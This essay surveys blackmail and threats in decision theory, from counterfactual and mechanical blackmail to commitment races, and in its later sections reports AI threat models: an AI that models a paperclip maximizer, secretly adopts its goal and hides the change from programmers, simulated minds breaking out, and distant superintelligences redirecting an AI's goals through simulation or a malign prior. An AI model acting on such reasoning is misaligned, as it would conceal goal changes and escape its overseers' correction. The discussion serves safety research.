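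Agents that change their own tastes are a further problem for these tests. The commenter who proposed asking about incentives noticed that this test would reward people for making themselves slightly sadistic. Someone who has learned to enjoy hurting the target would hurt her even if she ignored incentives, so his demand for money would count as an offer to stop. The best-alternative test has the same loophole, because without a deal he would now most like to hurt her.

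The commenter's solution was to consider how the sadist became one. He would not have changed himself if he had expected her to ignore incentives, so she can treat the change as part of the threat. Asking which proposals she would welcome leads to the same answer, because she does not want people to become cruel so that they can charge her for mercy, and they have no reason to do so if she never pays. But she might well want to pay someone who was born a sadist, since her refusal could not have prevented his cruelty. She would therefore need to respond differently to two people with the same tastes and demands, and she would have to know their histories to choose correctly.

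The incentive test also leaves open what an agent who ignores incentives does by default. Nesov pointed out that she might give away $1,000, and a stranger who expected this would not need to threaten her.

These definitions also fit everyday institutions too well. In the 19th century, railway companies put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages to encourage people to buy second-class tickets. They would have had no reason to do so if passengers had ignored comfort. A state that threatens criminals with prison also pays for something it would rather not use, to influence them. One commenter did not want to conclude that he should disregard the law, but found it ugly to keep a list of organisations whose blackmail he would accept.

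### The baron and the winged sandal

In 2013 Armstrong brought back the baron and the countess in a comic story about how such definitions fail. It begins with a clear case of blackmail. The baron gives an acolyte embarrassing letters, with orders to publish them unless the countess hands over a valuable vase. Publication would hurt the baron too, so his plan makes sense only if it forces her to do something that benefits him. She would much prefer that he could not make such threats.

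The countess then acquires a left winged sandal, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The baron has seen the right sandal in a shop and rushes to buy it, to sell to her at an inflated price. He has no use for it himself, his plan makes sense only if it forces her to pay him, and she would rather buy it from the shop. The purchase therefore meets the same conditions as the letters, although many dealers earn a living this way.

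Armstrong keeps changing the details and asks after each change whether this is still blackmail. First, the baron already owns the shop and merely cancels an order to give its contents to charity. Later he hires a god to make a new sandal, which leaves the god too busy to make one for the countess. Once the sandal has cost him the equivalent of 19.98 silver pieces, he commits to accepting no less than 20, although he would still profit at 19.99. Finally, he considers giving it to her as a present but decides against it. It is hard to say where in the series the answer becomes no.

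Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström ran into the same difficulty in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They considered an AI that protects itself from blackmail by changing its own goals so that it would hate giving in. Blackmailers who could see the change would probably leave it alone. But the AI would need to distinguish blackmail from an opponent who demands $80 of a $100 prize, one who reasonably asks for $50, and a barista who will not sell a coffee for less than $3.95. Too broad a rule might stop it from paying a rival to become an ally.

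A decision theory could avoid this problem by not relying on the concept of blackmail. If an agent can calculate which policy will leave it best off, given how others would respond to each policy, it can refuse threats and accept offers without having to classify them.

### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein tested this approach on a case they call counterfactual blackmail. A wealthy AI trades on the stock market. A researcher has obtained its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, it stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending him $100 million. The researcher is very cautious, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

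Suppose the AI follows CDT and the researcher has released the virus. The AI loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. The researcher can foresee this, which is why he released the virus. If the AI were going to refuse, he would not have released it, and the AI would have lost nothing.

A CDT agent that knew someone was about to steal its code would commit itself to refusing, because the commitment would cause the thief to predict a refusal. Soares and Fallenstein therefore considered a version of CDT in which the agent always follows the policy it would have been best to adopt. Such an agent compares "always pay" with "never pay", finds that "never pay" is better, and still refuses after it sees the virus.

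This repair fails if the agent cannot causally affect the prediction. In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. Becoming an agent that refuses to pay would protect it, but a CDT agent reasons that the researcher is studying an old copy whose choices it can no longer affect. If that copy would not rewrite itself, he will release the virus anyway, and an agent that has committed to refusing will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. An agent that was sure of this would pay $49 million to avoid rewriting itself to refuse.

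Acausal blackmail resembles retro blackmail more than the original case, because a target cannot cause a distant mind to predict anything. To refuse on principle, she has to treat the prediction and her own choice as results of the same reasoning, like two calculators working out the same sum. An agent that sees the researcher's copy of it this way concludes that if it rewrites itself, the copy will too, and the researcher will not release the virus. UDT combines this idea with the choice of policies.

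An EDT agent can lose money even when nobody threatens it. In another example, a trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows the truth sends it a message asking for $100 million. He sends it only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the message 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, while an agent that refuses loses only $0.6 million. A CDT agent correctly refuses, because paying never prevents a scandal.

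### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares applied FDT to a similar case with different amounts. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program to publish it, which would do $1,000,000 of damage to each of them. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours can stop it. She too runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay. The program notifies the target by letter.

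Agents who follow CDT or EDT pay when they get the letter, because $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. Both would have welcomed a chance to commit to refusing beforehand. Without that chance, they remain tempting targets.

An FDT agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure returned "pay" or "refuse" whenever it received such a letter. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure, so it changes with her answer. If the procedure returns "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer never runs the program and she loses nothing, so she refuses.

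If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent who would refuse never receives a letter. To find out what FDT recommends to someone who has received one, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer always identifies people who will pay, but has a small chance of mistaking a refuser for one of them.

| Chance that a refuser gets a letter | Average loss from a policy of paying | Average loss from a policy of refusing | What an FDT agent does |
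|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pays |

The break-even point is 0.1%, which is the payment divided by the damage. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent would pay. This must be a slip for 0.11%, since an error rate of 0.011% would lose her only $110 on average.)

At an error rate of 0.09%, the agent refuses even after receiving the letter, although she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She uses the letter to identify which output of her procedure she is choosing, which is its response to a letter. But she evaluates that response across all the cases in which it matters, including the far more common ones in which the blackmailer predicts that she would refuse and so sends no letter.

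Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this sounds odd. They argue that the agent would not want to switch to CDT for the occasion, because a procedure that switched would attract more blackmail. As far as they knew, FDT did at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They could not define fairness precisely. For example, someone could copy an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. This rule refers only to actions, but it guarantees that the FDT agent loses.

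### Paying one dollar to avoid ruin

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explained why the paper on functional decision theory (FDT), which he had refereed for a journal, did not convince him. In his example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal something that would ruin the victim unless she makes a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT tells her to refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such threats, but Schwarz objects that she has already received one, so avoiding the threat "isn't on the table".

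The example needs a very accurate predictor. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent would also pay unless the blackmailer's error rate were below one in a million. Schwarz could stipulate such a blackmailer, however, and his objection would then apply in full.

Schwarz also questioned whether FDT agents do better. Among people who have received a threat, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT lose everything. FDT looks better only if one also counts people who avoided a threat because of their disposition. He accepted that an engineer designing an agent should count them, and that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he preferred to judge a theory by its results in each decision problem, however the problem came about. He admitted that he could not prove from neutral premises that this standard was the right one.

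An engineer could also give a CDT agent a vengeful streak. If an agent would rather bring its blackmailer down with it than submit, refusing is its best choice even under CDT. Schwarz observed that such agents would seldom face blackmail either. Miller and colleagues later discussed an AI that uses the same principle, changing its goals so that it hates to give in. The benefits of refusing therefore do not by themselves favour FDT. However, an agent already following CDT would have no reason to acquire the streak in a case like retro blackmail, so someone would have to build it in from the beginning.

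Schwarz also objected that he knew of no good model of how to suppose that a function returns an output it cannot return, a gap Yudkowsky and Soares had conceded. The problem is stranger in blackmail cases with a perfect predictor, because the agent judges refusing entirely by situations in which she gets no letter and so never refuses anything.

One defender of functional decision theory (FDT) argued that a person reading a blackmail letter may be only a hypothetical in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that her decision settles whether she is real. On this view, if she refuses, she was probably never real. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

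### Guaranteed payoffs

The philosopher William MacAskill turned this complaint into a principle in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). "Guaranteed Payoffs" holds that an agent who knows for certain what each option will give her should choose the best one. In his example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. FDT recommends the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb.

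Bomb has the same structure as mechanical blackmail. Taking the right box corresponds to paying, and taking the left box to refusing. An agent who sees the bomb and takes the left box is like a refuser who has received a letter by mistake. At that error rate, a policy of taking the left box does better unless the agent values her life at more than 10^26 dollars.

FDT's defenders reply that the example focuses on a case that almost never happens. They compare the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at wonderful odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. One of them also gave a case in which following Guaranteed Payoffs earns less than violating it. A good predictor offers someone a bet on a fair coin in which she wins $2 or loses $1, but it will pay up only if it predicts that she would pay after losing. Someone who would pay makes 50 cents on average. Someone who follows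 Guaranteed Payoffs would keep her dollar after losing, so the predictor never pays her and she makes nothing.

MacAskill argues more broadly that acts, characters, dispositions and decision procedures can be evaluated separately, and that the best of one kind need not go with the best of another. A moral theory might recommend the set of rules with the best consequences and still accept that following them sometimes makes things worse. Parfit had made the same point about his threat-ignorer, who was right to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but wrong to act on it when that meant dying for a coconut. FDT's supporters think these levels should agree, so that the best procedure chooses the best policy and the best policy determines the right act. They count it against CDT that a CDT agent would often choose to become a different kind of agent.

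Both objections rely on evidence that a prediction has gone wrong, such as a letter or a visible bomb. The target of acausal blackmail never receives such evidence. She can only infer whether a distant mind is threatening her, partly from what it would predict about her. If she is sure she would refuse, and that it threatens only people who would pay, she should conclude it is not threatening her. Even under CDT, she should then keep her money. If she is sure she would pay, she should pay under CDT. Either policy is therefore consistent with CDT for such a target, and a firm refuser does not have to accept FDT's answer in Bomb.

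### From rationality to commitment

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a more recent LessWrong post, argues that the two sides are mistaken about where they disagree. According to the post, almost everyone agrees that a person should, if she can, become someone who refuses threats before she receives one. They disagree only about what she should do if she already faces a threat and has never considered the question, or what an AI should do if it is threatened the moment it comes into existence.

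According to the post, refusing makes sense for such an agent only if she accepts some unusual claim about reality. She might believe that other branches of reality exist and that her refusal spares her counterparts there. She might think that refusing makes her situation impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or she might regard herself as an abstract computation that determines what happens in the physical world. She needs none of these claims if the blackmailer predicts people by running detailed simulations, since she might be in one. The author is sympathetic to such claims but thinks that FDT's defenders should state them openly. Wei Dai commented that his original post on UDT had done so, and agreed that the presentation of FDT had emphasized them less.

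The same author has proposed a more modest alternative called commitment theory. It recommends that a person commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Someone who has done this refuses the blackmailer to keep her earlier commitment. The theory does not claim that refusing is rational once a threat has arrived. It revives the "free precommitment" that a commenter suggested in March 2010, and it leads to nearly the same choices as FDT.

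The proposal answers Schwarz and MacAskill by granting their main point, that refusing is irrational, while the blackmailer's target refuses anyway. But her commitment to refuse protects her only if the blackmailer's prediction takes it into account, which it would not if he had studied only an earlier version of her, as in retro blackmail. The author thinks that humans need not worry about this, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for the difference to matter. Whether a person could keep such a commitment when her life was at stake is a question for psychology.

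### Blackmailers who do not respond to refusal

All these arguments for refusing assume that a refuser is less likely to face a threat. Suppose that a blackmailer threatens people who would pay with probability a, and people who would refuse with probability b. If the payment is P and the harm is H, a policy of paying loses aP on average and a policy of refusing loses bH. Refusing is better only if

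a / b > H / P

In mechanical blackmail, the harm H is 1,000 times the payment P, so refusing does better than paying only if people who would pay are more than 1,000 times as likely to get a letter as people who would refuse. In counterfactual blackmail, the harm is only one and a half times the payment. The two policies would do equally well there if the blackmailer judged people correctly just 60% of the time, threatening 60% of payers and 40% of refusers.

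If the blackmailer ignores what his targets would do, a equals b, and refusing prevents nothing. An FDT agent would then pay whenever the harm was greater than the payment, just as a CDT agent would. The same is true if the blackmailer chooses his targets by a crude statistic. MacAskill gives the example of a predictor who knows only whether someone is Scottish or English. FDT would normally treat such a pattern as a correlation that the agent's choice cannot affect, although some of its defenders think her choice might be linked to the choices of people with a similar background.

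A commenter on Nesov's post saw this in 2010 and suggested refusing only blackmailers who can model their target accurately. But he noticed that a capable blackmailer could pretend to be less intelligent, and that blackmailers in general would gain from being known to ignore whether a target would give in. He compared them to poison frogs. The poison does not help a frog that has already been eaten and serves only to make eating frogs a bad idea, and an individual predator cannot talk a frog out of being poisonous.

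But a blackmailer who ignores refusals must bear the losses they cause. With the amounts in mechanical blackmail, he gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $1,000,000 over each person who refuses, so he makes money only if more than 99.9% of his targets pay. If he makes threats for profit, a few stubborn people would be enough to ruin him, even though each of them would have done better to pay.

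It also matters how he became unresponsive, as the commenter FAWS had recognised in March 2010. If he made himself that way because he expected people to give in, he is like the self-made sadist, and a general policy of refusing might have stopped him. It then matters whether he or the people he threatens settle on a policy first. Later writers studied that contest and compromises such as giving in with some probability.

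The target of a distant blackmailer would have to work out, without seeing anything it had done, that it ignores refusals, that it did not become that way in order to exploit people like her, and that it would carry out its threat. Unless she can model it well enough to know these things, her choice cannot depend on them, and by Yudkowsky's argument of July 2010 the blackmailer has no motive to carry out the threat on her account.

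## The same advice as a design rule for AI systems, from 2015

An AI might lack the protection that people get from being unable to model a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had acknowledged in 2014 that two AIs that knew enough about each other could overcome the obstacle that stops a human from setting herself up for blackmail. His advice to Roko became a rule for designers on Arbital, a website where he explained problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend). According to the page *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an AI should not think about alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences, or about minds that might be simulating it, unless its makers are extremely confident that it is robust and shares their values.

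### Four dangers of modelling alien minds

The page lists four things that could go wrong:

- To predict a hostile superintelligence, the AI might in effect run one inside itself, and the simulated mind might find a way to break out.
- The AI might come to believe that it is probably in a simulation, where the causes of everything it observes are whatever a distant superintelligence wants them to be.
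- The AI might give in to blackmail.
- If the AI modelled a civilisation in enough detail, the beings in the model might be sentient, and the AI could harm them. Arbital calls this "mindcrime".

In the blackmail example, the AI models a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical mind common in writing about AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. The AI concludes that the maximizer will do something very bad unless the AI immediately adopts the goal of making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.

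An AI target differs from a frightened human in two ways. A capable AI might be able to tell a real policy from a bluff, which gives a blackmailer a motive to follow through. An AI that had given in would also now want paperclips and have no wish to change back, whereas a person who gives in can regret it the next day.

Designers could instead try to build an AI that ignores threats, but without a settled definition of blackmail, they could not be sure in advance that it would refuse to give in once they let it model others.

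Arbital therefore proposes that the first advanced AI should not think about aliens. According to the page, no known task requires it, except perhaps that of a "Sovereign", an AI that acts on its own judgement about what would be best for the world. An AI designing a better battery does not need to think about distant minds. The page adds that an agent is safe from these dangers to the extent that it cannot model a dangerous mind or does not consider logical decision theories. An AI that assumed every other agent followed CDT would not expect a distant blackmailer to punish it, just as Alice does not expect punishment from a Bob who follows CDT.

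### How simulated copies could mislead an AI

Yudkowsky (2016) explains the danger from simulations in more detail in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. It affects AIs that care about the causes of their observations. One such design is DWIM ("do what I mean"), in which the AI receives keystrokes, works out who typed them, and tries to do what those people wanted. This should stop it from following a badly worded instruction literally, but it also makes the AI's behaviour depend on its beliefs about who is typing.

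The attack would work like this:

1. A distant superintelligence simulates many AIs of this type and gives them the observations that a real one would have.
2. The real AI cannot tell by introspection whether it is the original or a copy.
3. If it expects the copies to outnumber the original, it concludes that it is probably a copy.
4. In the simulations, the superintelligence decides who or what produces the keystrokes, and what these "programmers" want.
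5. The AI tries to please its most probable programmers, and so does what the superintelligence wants.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies for each original, and that the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of the 1,001. It then believes with a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, that it is in a simulation and its human programmers aren't real. It can't find out by examining the keystrokes, because they are the same in every case. The superintelligence controls what the AI concludes, since it decides what causes the keystrokes in 1,000 of the 1,001 cases and the humans decide it in only one.

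Yudkowsky points out that the immediate harm comes from the original AI's own model of the superintelligence. The superintelligence never touches that AI. If the model is accurate and the superintelligence follows a logical decision theory, the superintelligence can treat its choice to run the copies as linked to the AI's prediction of that choice, just as Bob's policy is linked to Alice's prediction of him. An AI that had never considered such minds would have no reason to expect copies, however many there were.

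The superintelligence could gain control of everything the AI could later affect, and simulating the AI would take much less effort than that control is worth. Like a blackmailer who would rather bluff, it would prefer that the AI expect the simulations without its having to run them. A commenter on the page thought that a sufficiently good model would rule out bluffing. If the AI could not be fooled, the superintelligence would run the simulations, since simulating an AI at an early stage of development would take extremely little computation.

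Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI uses "naturalized induction" or something similar to reason about what causes its observations, which means that it treats itself as a part of the world it is trying to explain.
- It expects distant superintelligences to follow logical decision theories and to care about what happens in our part of the universe.
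- Someone can redirect its goals by changing its beliefs about its environment.

Keeping the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences would remove the condition about what it expects of them. Designers could also work on its goals. Yudkowsky suggested thinking twice about any design in which the AI's beliefs alone could lead to a catastrophe, without a check that depends on direct observation. If the check is a switch, for example, the programmers can press it themselves, and no distant mind can make the AI believe otherwise. He also hoped for safeguards that would sound an alarm when an AI began to imagine distant minds imagining how to hack it.

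*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. A commenter on Arbital recalled that Nelson had wanted a friendly AI to use simulations to influence an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky credited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with recognising the security problem, but Christiano declined to have it named after him. He thought many people, presumably including Roko, had seen it before he wrote about it, and that having his name on it would probably do him no good.

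### Manipulation without a threat

The AI in this scenario receives no threat or demand that it could refuse, so a policy of ignoring threats would not protect it. The countess knows that paying the baron leaves her worse off, but an AI that mistakes programmers invented by a superintelligence for its own thinks it is doing its job. Not modelling distant minds may therefore be the main defence for an AI of this type.

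The AI might instead adopt a policy of acting as if it were the original. Suppose the original's choices matter a million times as much as a copy's, because only the original can affect the world outside the simulations. If each copy counts for 1 unit, the 1,000 copies count for 1,000 in total and the original for 1,000,000, so the AI should act as the original even though it is 99.9% sure that it is a copy. This calculation, which is not on the Arbital page, works for an AI that already knows what it values. But an AI that learns its values from whoever seems to be at the keyboard would have to work out who that is before it could judge how much anything matters.

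Commenters on the page also disputed the 99.9% figure. One thought that an AI that gave equal weight to every possible copy of itself would already have made a serious mistake in learning. If it were 99.999% sure of being simulated, it might make tens of thousands of errors. But after about a hundred wrong predictions that it was in a simulation, it ought to learn the general lesson that it isn't in one. If it made only a few such errors, its programmers could limit the damage by correcting them, although the errors might occur in many of its prediction systems at once.

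The reply was that this kind of correction removes only false beliefs. If a superintelligence really is running a million indistinguishable copies of an AI, the AI has not obviously made a mistake in thinking it is probably one of them, and the defence would have to work in that case too.

### The universal prior

Christiano made a related argument in 2016 about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, an idealised way of predicting a sequence of data. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Christiano argued that some very short programs might generate whole universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants could work out that someone elsewhere was using this prior to make important decisions. They could make their universe output a sequence that matched that person's data up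 to a crucial moment and then diverged in a way that suited them. Because the program is so short, the prior would give these manipulated predictions a lot of weight.

In a discussion under *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critic objected that the inhabitants could not know which feature of their universe counted as its output, so their guesses would be no better than chance. Christiano answered that they could try many features at once, for instance by arranging star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern. The sequence they want to imitate might come from a single camera on Earth, which a program would also be very unlikely to read from.

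*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how a former sceptic came to partly accept the argument. The universal prior does not assume that its user is part of the universe it describes, and the writer came to see this as a mistake that others could exploit. But the attack works only if the other universe is simple, evolves intelligent life fairly early, and has plenty of computing power. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing universes they can never reach. The writer guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

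A commenter there suggested the familiar remedy of refusing to do what such simulators want, since they would try to manipulate the agent only if it worked. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can decide how to respond, and that manipulated hypotheses would feel like any other beliefs about the world. Unlike a target of blackmail, who knows whose demand she is refusing, an agent with corrupted beliefs may not know that there is anyone to refuse.

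### Keeping an AI from asking about aliens

A person can follow Yudkowsky's advice by thinking about something else, but Arbital acknowledges two difficulties in applying it to an AI. First, knowing about other minds might help the AI achieve its goals, so its designers would have to counteract its incentive to study them. Second, they would have to keep the AI from considering a question that a capable reasoner would naturally ask. The page's example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. Seriously trying to answer it involves considering what alien civilisations might be like and what they might do.

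A commenter on the companion page about simulations thought it futile to try to stop sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans could already imagine, and was more hopeful about straightforward ways of making the scenarios harmless. The objection is stronger for language models, because they learn from text that presumably includes these discussions. However, reading about a distant blackmailer involves much less than modelling one in detail.

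Christiano also criticised the main page. In comments that *distant SIs*, a copy of the page, reproduces in part, he said that he found the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He gave three reasons:

- It would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that having an AI speculate about aliens became the best way to build a powerful one. He thought that such slow development was a dead end for other reasons.
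- An AI with that much computing power would surely be thinking about how to think. It would then need an accurate sense of its own robustness, and designers have to solve that problem anyway.
- People who warn AI researchers about something that sounds crazy need unusually strong grounds. If such warnings keep turning out to be baseless, researchers will dismiss the real ones too.

Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of an AI whose designers had deliberately limited what it wanted. Such an AI might be intelligent enough to be extremely dangerous but do only a fraction of what it could because of its preferences. A hostile mind simulated inside it would be smaller but would not have those limits. He agreed that the problem would not be high on his list of things to explain to people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously.

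His reply narrows the disagreement. Christiano's point about robustness applies best to an AI that protects itself, which an AI with deliberately limited aims might not do unless its designers had thought of it. But Christiano was answering only the worry about a simulated mind breaking out, so his reasons mostly don't apply to the blackmail example.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) returns to the problem for AI models that only make predictions. It calls the problem "anthropic capture", where "anthropic" refers to reasoning about which observer one is. If a model thought its training data likely came from a simulation, it might keep believing this whatever situation its users asked it to assume. One hope is that the model would never represent the possibility, because it can do well in training without it. This would achieve what Arbital proposed without anyone having to forbid the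 question. Another hope is that the model would consider the possibility and dismiss it.

### After advanced AI exists

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists these dangers as possible results of an AI's ability to model other agents' psychology. Understanding its programmers or the people it works for requires much the same ability, so an AI might become able to model a blackmailer without anyone intending it.

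Wei Dai, who introduced UDT, worried in a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that the usual reassurance would no longer hold once advanced AI exists, whether or not the AI was aligned. His concern gives a person who cannot model a distant mind no new reason to expect blackmail. But it does mean that even an AI that shared human values could be a target, and people who had entrusted their future to it might then lose a great deal.

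Dai thought that fully understanding the issue would require solving philosophical problems that humans probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. He therefore wanted AIs whose philosophical competence keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' mistakes instead of deferring to them. Dai (2018) had warned in *Beyond astronomical waste* that no experiment seems able to show whether answers to such questions are right, and that one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning could waste an enormous amount of value.

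Arbital's rule conflicts with Dai's hope, because an AI cannot become good at reasoning about distant minds if it never thinks about them. But the two could apply at different times. The rule is for early systems whose makers are not yet sure of them, and in 2010 Yudkowsky had already proposed leaving acausal trades to a friendly AI that could handle them. Deciding when to lift the restriction would be difficult, because people would have to judge the AI's competence in a subject they do not understand well themselves.

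No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test how current models reason about acausal threats, or whether any of them meets Yudkowsky's three conditions. The closest is *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which deals with ordinary threats made to a model in words. One of its prompts tells the model never to give in to threats that are not credible and always to give in to highly effective ones. A model that followed the second instruction would be an attractive target for blackmail.

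## Commitment races and partial resistance, 2019 to 2026

A target who refuses every threat is safe as long as the blackmailer adjusts to her refusal. But if he has committed to punishing anyone who refuses, and she has committed to never giving in, he carries out the threat and both get the result they most wanted to avoid. A LessWrong reader foresaw an arms race of such commitments in 2010, but no one described the problem at length until 2019.

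### Two commitments that collide

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out the problem of commitment races in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He focused on agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. These agents ignore how their options came about, including whether someone deliberately made the alternatives worse. He called them "consequentialists", using the word more narrowly than usual, and described them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect.

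In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other can only swerve or crash. The first to do this wins, so each driver wants to commit before the other. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Committing "first" here means committing before thinking about what the other agent will do, not committing earlier in clock time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace, and a consequentialist adapts to whatever commitments it has discovered by the time it chooses. It therefore gains by committing before it makes those discoveries, even if the two agents never meet. Kokotajlo thought this pressure would be especially strong in acausal bargaining, where many others may be predicting an agent's thoughts and acting on their predictions. The same pressure makes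 it tempting to become updateless, which is like making many commitments at once.

Committing early is risky because the agent still knows very little. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

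The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard formulas for dividing a gain. Nash's picks the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but suppose the two systems are dividing 10 units of something, the second has no use for more than 5, and both get nothing if they disagree. Nash's formula gives them 5 each. The other formula gives the first system 6.67 and the second 3.33, because the first could have gained up to 10 and the second only 5. If each system insists on the formula that favours it, they claim 11.67 units between them, and each regards the other as the bully.

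One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replied that the race pushes agents to commit before they have become that intelligent. Another objection is that people seldom ruin each other this way. He answered that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asked readers to imagine what would have happened if she could have made any threat credible. He had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was now glad that he couldn't actually bind himself.

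Kokotajlo held these claims tentatively and did not think disastrous commitments were the default outcome. But his argument gives a reason two parties might never reach the equilibrium Yudkowsky had called obvious, since each may commit itself before taking the other's policy into account.

### When knowing less is an advantage

It seems odd that an agent could gain from knowing less about its opponent. The computer scientist Gary Drescher had already found a version of Newcomb's problem in which this happens, known as "agent simulates predictor". The agent follows UDT and has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot simulate her, but it knows which decision theory she follows and how powerful she is. The problem then unfolds as follows:

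1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it has predicted.
2. She now regards the prediction as a fixed fact. Whatever it is, taking both boxes earns her $1,000 more, so she takes both.
3. The predictor can foresee this without knowing any details of her reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty.
4. She gets $1,000. If she had predictably taken one box, she would have got $1,000,000.

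Updateless decision theory (UDT) fails here because the agent ignores what she has observed but not what she has calculated. She has much more computing power than the predictor, so she can calculate its prediction, and she then adapts her choice to it.

The same thing can happen in bargaining. Suppose two players each write down a sum of money, and each gets the sum they wrote unless the total exceeds $10, in which case both get nothing. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can write $9. The superintelligence predicts this and, like the countess with the baron's tactic, treats it as settled, so it can do no better than write $1.

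This is another reason not to model a blackmailer. Someone who tried to work out what a distant superintelligence had committed itself to doing would repeat the powerful agent's mistake of looking for a fixed fact to adapt to. If she leaves the question alone, she is more like the player who writes $9, and a superintelligence that predicts her will find that none of its commitments would change what she does.

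One commenter on Kokotajlo's post compared this defence to wearing a blindfold in Chicken. A driver who cannot see whether his opponent still has a steering wheel gives the opponent no reason to throw it away. Kokotajlo answered that an agent you refuse to simulate may still be able to see you. He thought of the refusal as a commitment to act on what one already believes. Being seen is no drawback for a target, because she wants the blackmailer to see that she will not respond.

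However, the blackmailer can reason in the same way. If it learns that its targets refuse, it will leave them alone and gain nothing. It may therefore prefer to commit before finding out, hoping that they will study it and give in. Kokotajlo accepted that the incentive to move first applies equally to commitments meant to exploit others and those meant to prevent exploitation. If both parties conclude that they are better off not studying each other, their commitments will conflict. A participant in an earlier LessWrong discussion had noticed a related problem for TDT agents, which cannot simply decide to think less than their opponents because opponents who reason the same way may make the same decision.

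*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on the idea that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other party. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made a weaker claim instead, that a small overlap between the two sides' demands need not escalate into disaster.

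Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that an acausal blackmailer gains nothing by committing to punish people who have not modelled it. The commitment race is therefore mainly a problem for minds that can predict each other, such as two advanced AI systems.

### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky doubted that sensible agents would get into commitment races. His reply to Kokotajlo used the Ultimatum game, in which two players share $10 only if they agree on a division. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player would average slightly less than the $5 they could get by asking for a fair share. Committing to the demand earlier would not help, because the probability of agreement would stay the same.

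The same rule covers larger demands. The probabilities and averages in this table are upper limits, since the target agrees slightly less often than shown:

| Other player demands | Target agrees with probability | Other player's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

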